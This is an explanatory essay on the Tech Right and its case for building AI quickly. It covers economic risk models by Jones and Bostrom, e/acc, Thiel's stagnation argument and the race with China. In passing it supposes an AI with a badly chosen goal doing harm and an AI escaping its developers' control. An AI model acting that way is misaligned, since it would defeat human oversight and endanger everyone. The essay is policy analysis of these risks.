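# The Tech Right, xAI and the pursuit of rapid superintelligence

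## Who are the Tech Right?

The Tech Right is a loose group of technology founders, investors and writers, most of them American, who hold right-wing political views and treat fast technological progress as a central political aim. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, is the most famous of them. Many of the others are venture capitalists, who invest in young companies hoping that a few will grow enormously. Most of the group backed Donald Trump for president in 2024, and most want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance quickly under few binding rules. The group has no membership list or common programme, so people disagree about who belongs to it.

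Much of the Tech Right's politics depends on how capable AI may become. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks. The same system could draft a contract, find the fault in a program and plan an experiment, each about as well as a trained person. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for either, and experts disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. The companies closest to building either are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Musk founded in 2023.

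Since September 2026 the US government has used "super intelligence" to mean any AI, including customer-service chatbots. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", according to Cybernews' *"Super intelligence" fan Elon Musk promises to rename SpaceXAI* (2026). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, either at the time of the purchase (Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's "super intelligence" demand*) or in July (The Standard's *Elon Musk renames SpaceXAI to SpaceX Super Intelligence*). In October Musk adopted the government's term and renamed the company SpaceXSI. The new name does not mean that the company has built a superintelligence in the strict sense, and xAI remains the clearest name for it.

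### Where the name comes from

Richard Hanania, a political writer who has never worked in technology, proposed the label "Tech Right" in *Understanding the Tech Right* (2023) for a set of people he had been reading and, in some cases, getting to know. RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* credits him with coining the term, but he claims only to have been the first writer to popularise it. He wanted it to replace TESCREAL, an acronym that the AI critic Timnit Gebru had coined for a cluster of futurist philosophies, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Gebru and the academic Émile Torres saw the cluster as a dangerous ideology on the rise. Hanania thought they had identified something real, but he agreed with most of the ideology and disliked the acronym.

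Hanania's definition starts from whether a person accepts hierarchy and whether they welcome change. On his map, which he admits is simplified, American conservatives accept hierarchy and resist change, while liberals do the reverse. The Tech Right accepts inequality and welcomes change, a combination that Hanania thought led naturally to support for free markets. Its acceptance of inequality rests partly on a belief that biology explains much of the difference between individuals and between groups. Hanania presented this belief as simply following the science, but the claim about groups is heavily contested. The same belief leads the Tech Right to oppose affirmative action and diversity programmes, which Hanania grouped under "wokeness".

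Hanania conceded that much of this sounds like libertarianism, but he saw two differences. Libertarians oppose nearly all government spending, whereas the Tech Right supports spending on cutting-edge science and research (partly, he suspected, out of self-interest). The Tech Right also favours strict policing, while libertarian donors had been funding criminal justice reform. He thought the gap with mainstream conservatives was wider. The Tech Right he described wanted talented immigrants, and he himself likened immigration restriction to affirmative action for Americans, since both put group membership ahead of productivity. It was also enthusiastic about IVF and gene editing, which religious conservatives distrust. Its patriotism was more for America as the one country still able to do great things than for America as it is.

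Hanania barely mentions AI in the essay. He remarks that some members think people who fear an AI catastrophe have a good argument, though these members usually dismiss climate change and misinformation as overblown. So in 2023 someone could belong to the Tech Right and still worry about superintelligence. The demand for fast, lightly regulated AI became characteristic of the group only later.

Other parts of the description are also out of date. By 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade* portrayed a fairly assertive nationalist group whose views were some distance from free-market globalism. The group was preoccupied with China, wanted to bring vital manufacturing back to America, and was comfortable with companies working closely with the state on defence. It still largely supported immigration but would tolerate a crackdown.

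Hanania has since turned against the people he named. He had hoped that self-made entrepreneurs with scientific backgrounds would make the Republican Party more factual and more friendly to markets. His original essay included a warning, the story of a friend in biotechnology who would not believe that conservatives were more likely than liberals to ban his work, whatever evidence Hanania showed him. By October 2024 he was complaining that businessmen who supported Trump regularly fell for fake news, in *The Catturd to Silicon Valley Billionaire Pipeline Must Be Broken* (Hanania, 2024). The following spring he called his own vote for Trump a mistake, as recorded in the forum post *Three months in, evaluating three rationalist cases for Trump*.

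Hanania gave his fullest account in *Why the Tech Right Failed* (2026). He wrote that many members had come to doubt the 2020 election result and the scientific consensus on mRNA vaccines, and that they relied on random social media accounts instead of journalists and experts. He said DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Musk ran in 2025, had damaged the government's ability to function without saving meaningful money. Hanania is partisan, and he has discussed his earlier white nationalism, and his break with it, in an interview with Isaac Saul of the newsletter Tangle. But he watched these people talk in private group chats, and Thiel and Sacks had endorsed his 2023 book. His report of what they believed deserves more weight than his theory that clever people become credulous by keeping bad company.

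### The main figures

Three of the central members, including Musk, worked together at the payments company PayPal around 2000. Musk controls SpaceX, xAI, the social network X (formerly Twitter) and the carmaker Tesla. He left government in May 2025 and later fell out with Trump, but on 30 September 2026 he returned as a co-leader of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare, as Demarest (2026) reported in *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*. The study will run for 120 days and end in a public report with a classified annex, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Returns to Co-Lead Pentagon's Project Meridian on Future Warfare*.

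Peter Thiel, a German-born investor and partner in the venture firm Founders Fund, co-founded PayPal and then Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the Pentagon and to immigration enforcement. In 2016 he was Trump's most prominent supporter in technology, and in 2022 he put $15 million into the Senate campaign of JD Vance, now vice president, who had worked at another of his firms. On a 2021 podcast, replayed on Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, Vance cited Curtis Yarvin, a blogger hostile to democratic government, while urging Trump to fire mid-level civil servants and defy the courts if the courts objected. Vance is more an ally of the group than a member, and his remark does not show what Thiel or the others take from Yarvin.

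David Sacks, the third PayPal veteran, is a venture capitalist and co-host of the *All-In* podcast. He became Trump's "czar", or chief White House adviser, for AI and cryptocurrency. In March 2026 Trump made him co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. An official told Fox Business that Sacks would also keep his duties as czar (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*). On 4 October Trump picked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the new AI czar (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

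Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which managed $43 billion in 2024. Andreessen became known for co-founding the web browser company Netscape, and in 2023 he wrote the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", the Tech Right's best-known statement of belief. Horowitz has been more openly political. In December 2023 he announced that the firm's partners would for the first time fund candidates who shared their views on technology and oppose those who did not.

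Palmer Luckey founded Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons and surveillance towers, and now leads Project Meridian alongside Musk and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Joe Lonsdale co-founded Palantir with Thiel, runs the venture firm 8VC and set up the Cicero Institute, a think tank that works on state policy. Balaji Srinivasan, a cryptocurrency investor, matters mostly for what he writes and says. His college friend Noah Smith writes in *The Tech Right is not succeeding* (2025) that Srinivasan takes part in the private chats where much of the group's conversation happens.

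These men are connected through business as well as group chats. Founders Fund, a16z and 8VC have all invested in Anduril, and Vance held shares in it. Other people also want technology to advance faster. Jasmine Sun, a writer and former product manager at the publishing platform Substack, described the Tech Right on jasmi.news as one faction in a wider "progress coalition" that spans the political spectrum.

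### Why they moved right

Ten years ago most of Silicon Valley was socially liberal, suspicious of big government and loyal to the Democrats. Those who left the party seem to have turned against it well before they came to support Trump. In 2023 Musk, Sacks and Lonsdale backed Florida governor Ron DeSantis for president. In January 2024 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* judged that if the movement had a candidate, it was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then running as an independent. Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz did not endorse Trump until that July.

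Members tend to attribute the change to culture. Hanania argues that technology attracted an unusual number of clever nonconformists, who ignored politics until progressive ideas about race and sex took over the institutions around them and crime and homelessness became hard to miss in San Francisco. Covid completed the change. Silicon Valley had worried about the virus early, but California kept its restrictions long after vaccines arrived, and Musk moved Tesla to Texas over the issue. Fortune (2026) also dates the end of the old liberal-libertarian consensus to the Covid years. Andreessen places the change earlier and attributes it to young employees. He told the New York Times that the typical new Harvard graduate in 2006 wanted a promotion, but that by 2013 the typical recruit thought capitalism and technology were evil. The blog post *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms*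 calls this overblown, arguing that the industry was booming and full of willing engineers, and that workers of all ages had begun to face up to what it was doing to society.

Power in the workplace shifted from employees to employers at about the same time. When interest rates were low, start-ups competed for staff and chief executives were often afraid of their employees, according to Today Headline's *Why tech's Trump bet failed*. Rates then rose, jobs became scarce, and bosses no longer had to keep quiet. Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor, is less sympathetic in *The Sunday Interview* (2026), an episode of the podcast Straight White American Jesus. He sees a small class of billionaires reacting against social pressure after the pandemic and against the accountability that the #MeToo movement demanded of powerful men.

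In The New York Review of Books in September 2024, Ben Tarnoff noted that nearly all the converts were venture capitalists and that three Biden policies directly affected their business. The Securities and Exchange Commission treated most digital currencies as securities, which exposed crypto companies to securities law and lawsuits. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of large AI models to share safety-test results with the government. Andreessen feared that start-ups could never afford to comply and that the surviving companies would form "an OPEC of AI". Regulators also became more willing to block mergers. Investors get money out of a start-up mainly by selling it to a larger company or by selling shares to the public. Andreessen therefore accused Biden of favouring big technology companies while objecting that regulators stopped those companies from buying small ones.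 Tarnoff offers a good explanation, which is that venture capitalists want big companies to have enough money to buy their start-ups but not enough power to stop their next ones from competing successfully.

Tax was another reason for investors to support Trump. Biden proposed a minimum income tax of 25 per cent on households worth more than $100 million, which would have counted unrealised gains, meaning increases in the value of assets the owner has not sold. Venture capitalists normally value private start-ups themselves and have reason to value them highly. Under the proposal, a high valuation would have brought a high tax bill, and the tax authority would have had the final say on the valuation. Andreessen called the plan "the final straw", although Tarnoff saw no chance of Congress passing it. Defence contracts were a further reason to support Trump, because investors with stakes in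 companies such as Anduril expected more government business under him.

The journalist Jacob Silverman, in conversation with the economist Paul Krugman in *Gilded Rage*, argued that the men of the Tech Right did well under Biden and that their turn to the right had begun earlier. He pointed to Sacks, who in 2021 and 2022 campaigned hard to recall San Francisco's reformist district attorney, Chesa Boudin, and called the campaign a model for the rest of the country. Tarnoff's own figures partly support Silverman. American venture funds raised a record $128.3 billion in 2021 and $173 billion in 2022, both under Biden. Fundraising then fell by 60 per cent in 2023, but rising interest rates explain at least part of that drop.

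The right was also present in Silicon Valley long before this shift. Santa Clara County, the heart of the region, voted Republican in every presidential election from 1972 to 1984. The region's executives had grown rich on Cold War contracts, and their trade association led the lobbying that won a deep cut in capital gains tax in 1978. Democrats won the industry over in the 1990s with friendly policy and flattery, and some of the later resentment came from losing that flattery. Musk, for example, took it badly when Biden left him out of a White House event for electric car makers in 2021. A harder cultural conservatism also existed in the Valley in the 1990s. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* draws on the researcher Becca Lewis, who traces it to the investment guru George Gilder, who opposed feminism and promoted unbridled capitalism.

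McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, uses this longer view to split the group in two. He accepts that Andreessen and Horowitz are roughly what liberals take them for, former Democrats whom Biden's policies pushed away, but argues that Thiel has a settled hostility to established institutions. In January 2020, a year before Biden took office, Thiel was already writing of a "broken generational compact" that left younger Americans frozen out. For technologists like him, populism is what makes Trump's movement attractive, not something they merely tolerate. If McGillis is right, Hanania was mistaken in 2023 to call the alliance with populists a marriage of convenience, at least for Thiel's wing.

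Some of these explanations fit the dates better than others. Neither Covid nor Biden can explain the position of Thiel, who already supported Trump in 2016. Sacks and Andreessen had supported Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate, in 2012, so they were partly returning to the party. AI regulation cannot have created the group, because Hanania named it before Biden signed his AI order. Crypto enforcement, AI rules and the tax plan do fit the timing of Andreessen and Horowitz's shift from complaining to funding candidates, which took place between late 2023 and the summer of 2024.

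None of the accounts explains well why these particular people moved right. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, worked in the same region through the same years and kept to the centre or centre-left. Most venture capitalists faced the same tax proposal and did not back Trump either. Business interest probably made the move attractive to a whole class of investors, and who made it then depended on temperament and friendships, though this second part is a guess.

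### A small part of the industry

From the turn of the millennium, Silicon Valley gave 70 to 80 per cent of its political donations to Democrats, according to RealClearBooks, while banking and finance leaned Republican or split evenly. Biden won more than 72 per cent of the vote in Santa Clara County in 2020, and eight of the top twenty contributors to his 2024 campaign came from Silicon Valley before he withdrew. Tarnoff counted Musk and about a dozen other senior figures who had declared their support for Trump by September 2024, and concluded that Trump's supporters were a minority even among the industry's elite.

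Musk spent well over $250 million on the 2024 election, more than any other known individual donor. The other gifts Tarnoff had listed by September were far smaller. Lonsdale gave $1 million to a super PAC allied with Trump. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Doug Leone of the venture firm Sequoia Capital gave the same, and his colleague Shaun Maguire gave $300,000. A dinner at Sacks's house in June, at $300,000 a plate, raised $12 million. Thiel had given Trump's campaign nothing; he had told The Atlantic that the first Trump administration was crazier and more dangerous than he expected.

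Industry donation totals understate how Republican the industry's leaders are, because they combine founders with their staff. Hanania noted that employees give overwhelmingly to Democrats, while chief executives and corporate committees divide more evenly. Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Farther and Farther Right* claims that the change has spread beyond the leaders. It describes a happy hour for San Francisco writers where left-liberals mingled with rabid nationalists, and takes it as typical of a wider culture, but one party is weak evidence for that. The Washington Examiner, which has no reason to play down Republican gains, still found the industry more Democratic than Republican in 2025.

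The Tech Right's size matters less when a few members are willing to spend more on politics than anyone else in the industry has. Newcomer's *Big Tech Defied Tradition With a Risky Bet on Trump* (2026), published shortly before the November 2026 midterms, put Musk's spending for Republicans at almost half a billion dollars.

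## Why do its leading figures want AI built quickly?

Andreessen wants fast progress in AI because he thinks technology makes people richer and keeps them alive. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs a chip company, thinks the laws of physics favour more intelligence. Thiel fears a society that has stopped advancing, and much of the group fears losing to China. These arguments start from different beliefs about what AI is, and some contradict each other.

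### Growth, and the lives AI could save

Andreessen set out his case in two essays in 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* appeared on a16z's website in June, and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* followed in October. The manifesto is 5,221 words long, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Much of it is short statements that begin "We believe".

The manifesto's economic argument starts from the claim that everything good depends on growth. Andreessen thinks a society that stops growing ends up fighting over a fixed amount of wealth. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries have falling birth rates and natural resources are limited, which leaves technology. Intelligence produces technology, AI adds to the supply of intelligence, and free markets use the results better than any planner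 could. He concludes that society should develop AI as fast as markets will take it. Rachyl Jones (2023) noted in Fortune that Andreessen believes the world's population could easily reach 50 billion and then grow further on other planets.

Andreessen also makes a moral argument, quoted by TechRadar, that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He says that slowing AI down will therefore cost the lives of people it would have saved, and calls such deaths "a form of murder".

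The obvious objection to Andreessen's argument is that he counts only the lives AI might save. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, brought up the lives it might end. A drug regulator who delays a new medicine for a year of trials also lets some patients die, but hardly anyone calls that murder, because untested drugs kill people too. 404 Media argued that Andreessen was fighting a straw man, since most reasonable people like technology in general. That is a fair criticism of the manifesto's opening, which lists the lies people are supposedly told about technology, but it doesn't address the growth argument.

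In the June essay, Andreessen answers the first objection by describing AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He argues that it has no desires, so it cannot decide to kill anyone, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. But a system can be dangerous without being alive. A chess program wins without having any feelings about its opponent, and a capable system with a badly chosen goal could do harm in the same way. Andreessen also expects AI to make medical discoveries that people could not make alone, and it is hard to believe that a system this capable would be as easy to control as a toaster.

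The claim that delaying AI kills people depends on the risk of catastrophe being very small, and Andreessen's argument that it is rests mainly on how he defines AI. He does not seem to have dropped the argument, since he and Horowitz reposted their October 2023 conversation about the manifesto on 1 January 2026 (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026).

### What risk would the growth be worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption per person at an annual rate g but also has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T, for which to run it. Consumption then grows by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones treats all the growth and danger as arriving at once, after which any survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. The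 best T maximizes expected wellbeing, which is the chance of survival multiplied by how good life is for the survivors.

The answer depends on the value of a year of life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year is worth about $250,000, while consumption per person is about $40,000. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption. Jones calls this ratio v, and his rule is to keep running the AI as long as

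δ × v < g.

The left side is the expected loss from one more year of danger, and the right side is the gain from one more year of growth. With v at 6 and growth of 10 per cent a year, the AI is worth switching on only if the yearly risk of extinction is below about 1.7 per cent.

As people get richer, v rises because another dollar matters less to them and death takes away a better life. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the wellbeing gained from extra consumption shrinks. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but when γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit.

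If growth is 10 per cent and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, society should stop when v reaches 10, because the loss then equals the gain.

- With γ at 1, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, taking today's consumption as 1. The logarithm has to rise to 4, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. Society accepts a one in three chance of extinction.
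- With γ at 2, v equals seven times consumption, minus one. It reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7, or 57 per cent higher than today. That takes four and a half years, and the accepted risk of extinction is 4 per cent.
- With γ at 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years and the accepted risk is 2 per cent.

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these values is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures. The result is still a problem for anyone confident about the right speed, because a difference in risk that nobody can currently measure changes the best policy from 40 years of use to none.

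Jones's second model adds medical advances. In this model, society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts the AI, and a successful AI may also cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones also considers a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

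| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Most economists who use this kind of model assume that γ is above 1, and Jones found the results at 1 or below unappealing because they would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth. If γ is 2 or 3, growth is a poor reason to take a serious risk of extinction. Longer lives are a much better reason, because they offset the risk of death directly and their value isn't limited by how much extra wealth can improve a life. Andreessen's claim about saving lives therefore still supports his case, provided that AI would extend lives enormously, but his claims about abundance and a population of 50 billion add little.

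The model also implies that rich people should be more cautious than poor people about gambling on growth, since they gain less from higher consumption. By that reasoning, billionaires should be among the least willing to take the risk, unless they want longer lives. Thiel, at least, has funded anti-ageing research for many years.

These numbers depend on two debatable assumptions. Economists estimate γ from how individuals save and take financial risks, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cautions that it may not describe how much extinction risk humanity would accept. Jones also treats a one in ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would think it much worse, and he concedes that their view would lower the acceptable risk.

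Both models compare using AI with never using it or switching it off for good. Society has other options, such as spending money to make AI safer. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the Covid pandemic as a benchmark, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Society could also wait, and many people who want to slow AI down still want it eventually.

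### How long is it worth waiting?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom persuaded many people to worry about AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His recent work is more useful to the Tech Right because he is not part of it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so doing nothing is not safe either.

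His first, simple calculation starts with the roughly 40 years that people alive today have left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97 per cent. This limit depends heavily on how much the resulting medicine is assumed to extend life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

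Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. People keep dying in the meantime, so the best moment to launch is when the benefit of another year of safety work no longer outweighs the harm of another year of ordinary deaths. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth every year, then under his formula the best time to launch is when the risk falls to about 19 per cent. The wait would be around eight months if the risk started at 20 per cent, and a little over nine years if it started at 50 per cent. The wait is shorter if safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

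Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with their work. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

The mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled, and objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people alive now, although Bostrom's earlier work made the enormous number of possible future people central to the subject. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 95 per cent chance of death in exchange for a very long life. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss such consent.

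Bostrom stated the first limitation in his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and warned in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best date all things considered would depend on other factors. He did not conceal the omission, but it still matters. Jones's second model does count future people, and its result depends on whether medicine developed with AI lowers the death rate. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation also lives longer. But the second result assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If the same medicine would eventually arrive by another route, or through a safer AI built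 later, the case for taking the risk now is much weaker.

Bostrom's paper is the best support the Tech Right has for building AI quickly, but his plan requires someone able and willing to stop at the end if the tests go badly. Andreessen leaves this requirement out. He wants markets to set the pace, and companies in a close race have little reason to stop.

### What e/acc takes from physics

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement to advance technology, and AI above all, as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that a Twitter user calling himself "Beff Jezos" introduced it in May 2022, and that it met with both enthusiasm and bafflement. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that he was Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Andreessen named Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism in his manifesto.

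In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation. When an outside source feeds energy into matter, the matter may rearrange itself into forms that capture more of that energy and give it off as heat. Verdon sees life as one such form, and intelligence as something that helps living things find more energy. He treats companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources in the same way, and capitalism as a kind of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. He infers that the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow what he calls the "will of the universe" by speeding the process up.

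The physics does not support such a broad conclusion. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a detailed critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but disputes how Verdon uses it. England started from Gavin Crooks's 1999 result that a process becomes exponentially less likely to run in reverse the more entropy (roughly, disorder) it produces. He used this to compare how likely a system is to end up in different states. His equation has four terms. One favours states that dissipate more energy, and this is the only one e/acc needs. Another favours states closer to thermal equilibrium, which are usually dead. The other two concern how easily a change could reverse and how much the dissipated energy varies between possible routes. More dissipation makes a state more likely only if the other terms do not outweigh it.

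The critique illustrates this with a tree. Sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on a tree or on bare soil. The total is about the same, so dissipation gives the tree no advantage, and the soil is closer to equilibrium. Mercury absorbs about as much solar energy as Earth and has no life. England's theory also requires an external source of energy. Nobody knows of one outside the universe, so the theory cannot establish what the universe as a whole favours, though it can describe a puddle struck by lightning.

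Even if Verdon were right about the physics, it wouldn't follow that people ought to help civilisation grow. Nature also produced very high rates of infant death, and people were right to fight them. The critique adds that someone thrown from an aeroplane does not choose whether to obey gravity. Nobody would need a movement to encourage growth if the universe compelled it in the same way. If people can resist the tendency, they need some other reason to go along with it.

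Verdon could reply that he simply values intelligence and wants more of it, and that physics only explains how to get it. This is coherent, but the argument then depends on a value judgement that needs its own defence. Many people would reject that judgement once they saw what it implies. Verdon says e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and he expects intelligence to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. He compares people who fear this to a species scared of its own evolutionary offshoots. Someone who cares about particular people and their children has no reason to regard their replacement as progress.

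Verdon's argument against regulation is better, and it doesn't depend on thermodynamics. He argues that regulators' interventions often go wrong because they rely on crude models of a system too complicated to predict, whereas competition tries many things at once and keeps what works. He cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. But selection only works if some members survive. When a failed experiment closes one company, its competitors can learn from it, but if a failed experiment could kill everyone, running more of them only adds chances of disaster. And if a complicated system can't be predicted, we can't be confident that leaving it alone will turn out well.

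E/acc may matter more for its effect on morale than for its physics. Lonsdale interviewed Verdon on his podcast and presented e/acc as a response to people who spread distrust of technology. Verdon also has a business interest in the movement's success. His company, Extropic, makes chips that use random thermal noise to do AI calculations. In October 2025 the company showed its first hardware and claimed, based on simulations, that its design could run some small AI models on a ten-thousandth of the usual energy.

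### Thiel on stagnation and world government

Thiel wants progress for almost the opposite reason to Verdon. He thinks technology has advanced too slowly for half a century and might stop. In *The End of the Future*, a 2011 essay for National Review, he argued that computing had kept improving since the 1970s while most other fields had slowed. Passenger travel had become slower after Concorde was retired, energy was no cheaper, and progress in medicine and farming had disappointed. Founders Fund made the same complaint: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters." Thiel thought democracy depended on growth, because without it one group can gain only at another's expense, and politicians can't strike bargains that benefit most people.

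Thiel mostly blames regulation and a loss of nerve for what he sees as a slowdown in progress. Another possibility is that people made the easy discoveries first. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If that is right, removing regulations will not bring back the growth of the 1960s. But the finding gives Thiel a better argument for AI than he usually makes, since an AI that could do research would supply the extra researchers.

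Thiel expects only modest gains from AI. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that it was roughly comparable to the internet in the late 1990s. He thought it might add about one percentage point to annual growth for ten or fifteen years, and was unsure whether that would be enough to end the stagnation. He wanted to press ahead mainly because so little else was happening. Under Jones's rule, an AI that adds one percentage point to annual growth is worth running only if its yearly risk of causing extinction is below about 0.17 per cent. If Thiel's forecast is right, his case for AI holds only if the technology is quite safe, although a modest AI would probably be safer than a superintelligence.

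Thiel also argues against slowing AI down, on the grounds that fear of catastrophe could lead to global tyranny. If people come to believe that a technology could kill everyone, they will want somebody to control it. That control would have to cover every country, because research can always move to the place with the weakest rules. A body able to enforce it everywhere would be close to a world government, and if it became tyrannical, people would have nowhere to flee. Thiel, who is a Christian, describes this danger through the figure of the Antichrist, who in his version takes power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. In private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, which the Washington Post reported from recordings, he said that a modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wanted to stop science. His examples were the climate campaigner Greta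 Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

Bostrom takes the worry behind Thiel's theological argument seriously. His list of ways a pause could go wrong includes a strong system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. Like Thiel, he sees that without tight enforcement, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states, but that tight enforcement might make a temporary ban permanent.

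Nuclear weapons are the best evidence against Thiel's argument. Since 1970 most countries have accepted a treaty that limits who may have them, with international inspectors to check, and this has not led to a world government. Thiel can answer that several countries built the bomb anyway, and that fear also held back civilian nuclear power, which is the sort of loss he has in mind. AI might need more intrusive inspection than uranium does, or less if inspectors only had to watch a few very large data centres. His argument shows that enforcement has costs that should be counted, but not that every international rule leads to tyranny. Advanced AI could also give a would-be world ruler far better tools than a safety treaty would. Douthat put a version of this point to Thiel, whose company Palantir sells software that such a ruler would want.

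### When would a race with China justify speed?

Andreessen ends *Why AI Will Save the World* by arguing that the greatest danger is that China will achieve global dominance in AI and the West will not. He believes the Chinese Communist Party wants to use AI to control its population and intends to spread that model abroad. He wants American companies and the government to push AI into the economy and society as fast as they can. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

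Speed is the right response only if several things are true. China has to be close enough for American speed to affect who gets there first, and coming first has to bring an advantage that lasts more than a few months. American progress must not simply help China too, through theft, copying or the free release of models. The winner also has to be able to control what it builds, since an AI that escapes control would defeat both countries.

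The remaining condition is that the better chance of winning has to be worth the extra danger of hurrying. As an invented example, give an American victory a value of 1, a Chinese victory 0.5 and a catastrophe 0. Suppose that racing raises America's chance of coming first from 60 to 80 per cent, and that a slower programme carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worthwhile as long as its own risk of catastrophe stays below about 16 per cent. If a Chinese victory would be only slightly worse than an American one, with a value of 0.9, the limit falls to about 7 per cent. So people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about racing if they differ on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

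The usual objection is that both sides can reason this way. Each speeds up because of the other, their relative positions stay the same, and both face more risk. The standard reply is that China would not keep its side of an agreement. Bostrom accepts that neither side may be able to pause alone if the two are level. He suggests that both suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. This would require much less trust than a permanent ban, though both governments would still need to trust the inspections.

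Andreessen's remarks show some of the difficulty of combining open models with a lasting American lead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American systems on reasoning tasks, and let anyone download it. Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space race, but he also praised it as a gift to the world because it was open. He has good reason to like open models, which make it easier for start-ups to compete. But every open American model is also available in China, so a country that wants a lasting lead has to choose between openness and secrecy. Andreessen has generally argued for openness.

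### Do they believe AI could kill everyone?

The members still disagree about the risk of extinction, as they did when Hanania described them in 2023. Andreessen thinks people who fear it misunderstand what AI is. a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) presents worries about extinction as misplaced. Sacks dismisses the fear for another reason. In August 2025 he wrote on X that the "doomer" forecasts had been wrong because they had predicted that one AI would improve itself and leave the others far behind, whereas the leading models had stayed close together. This is evidence against only that scenario, since several evenly matched companies could each build something dangerous, and close competition gives all of them a reason to hurry.

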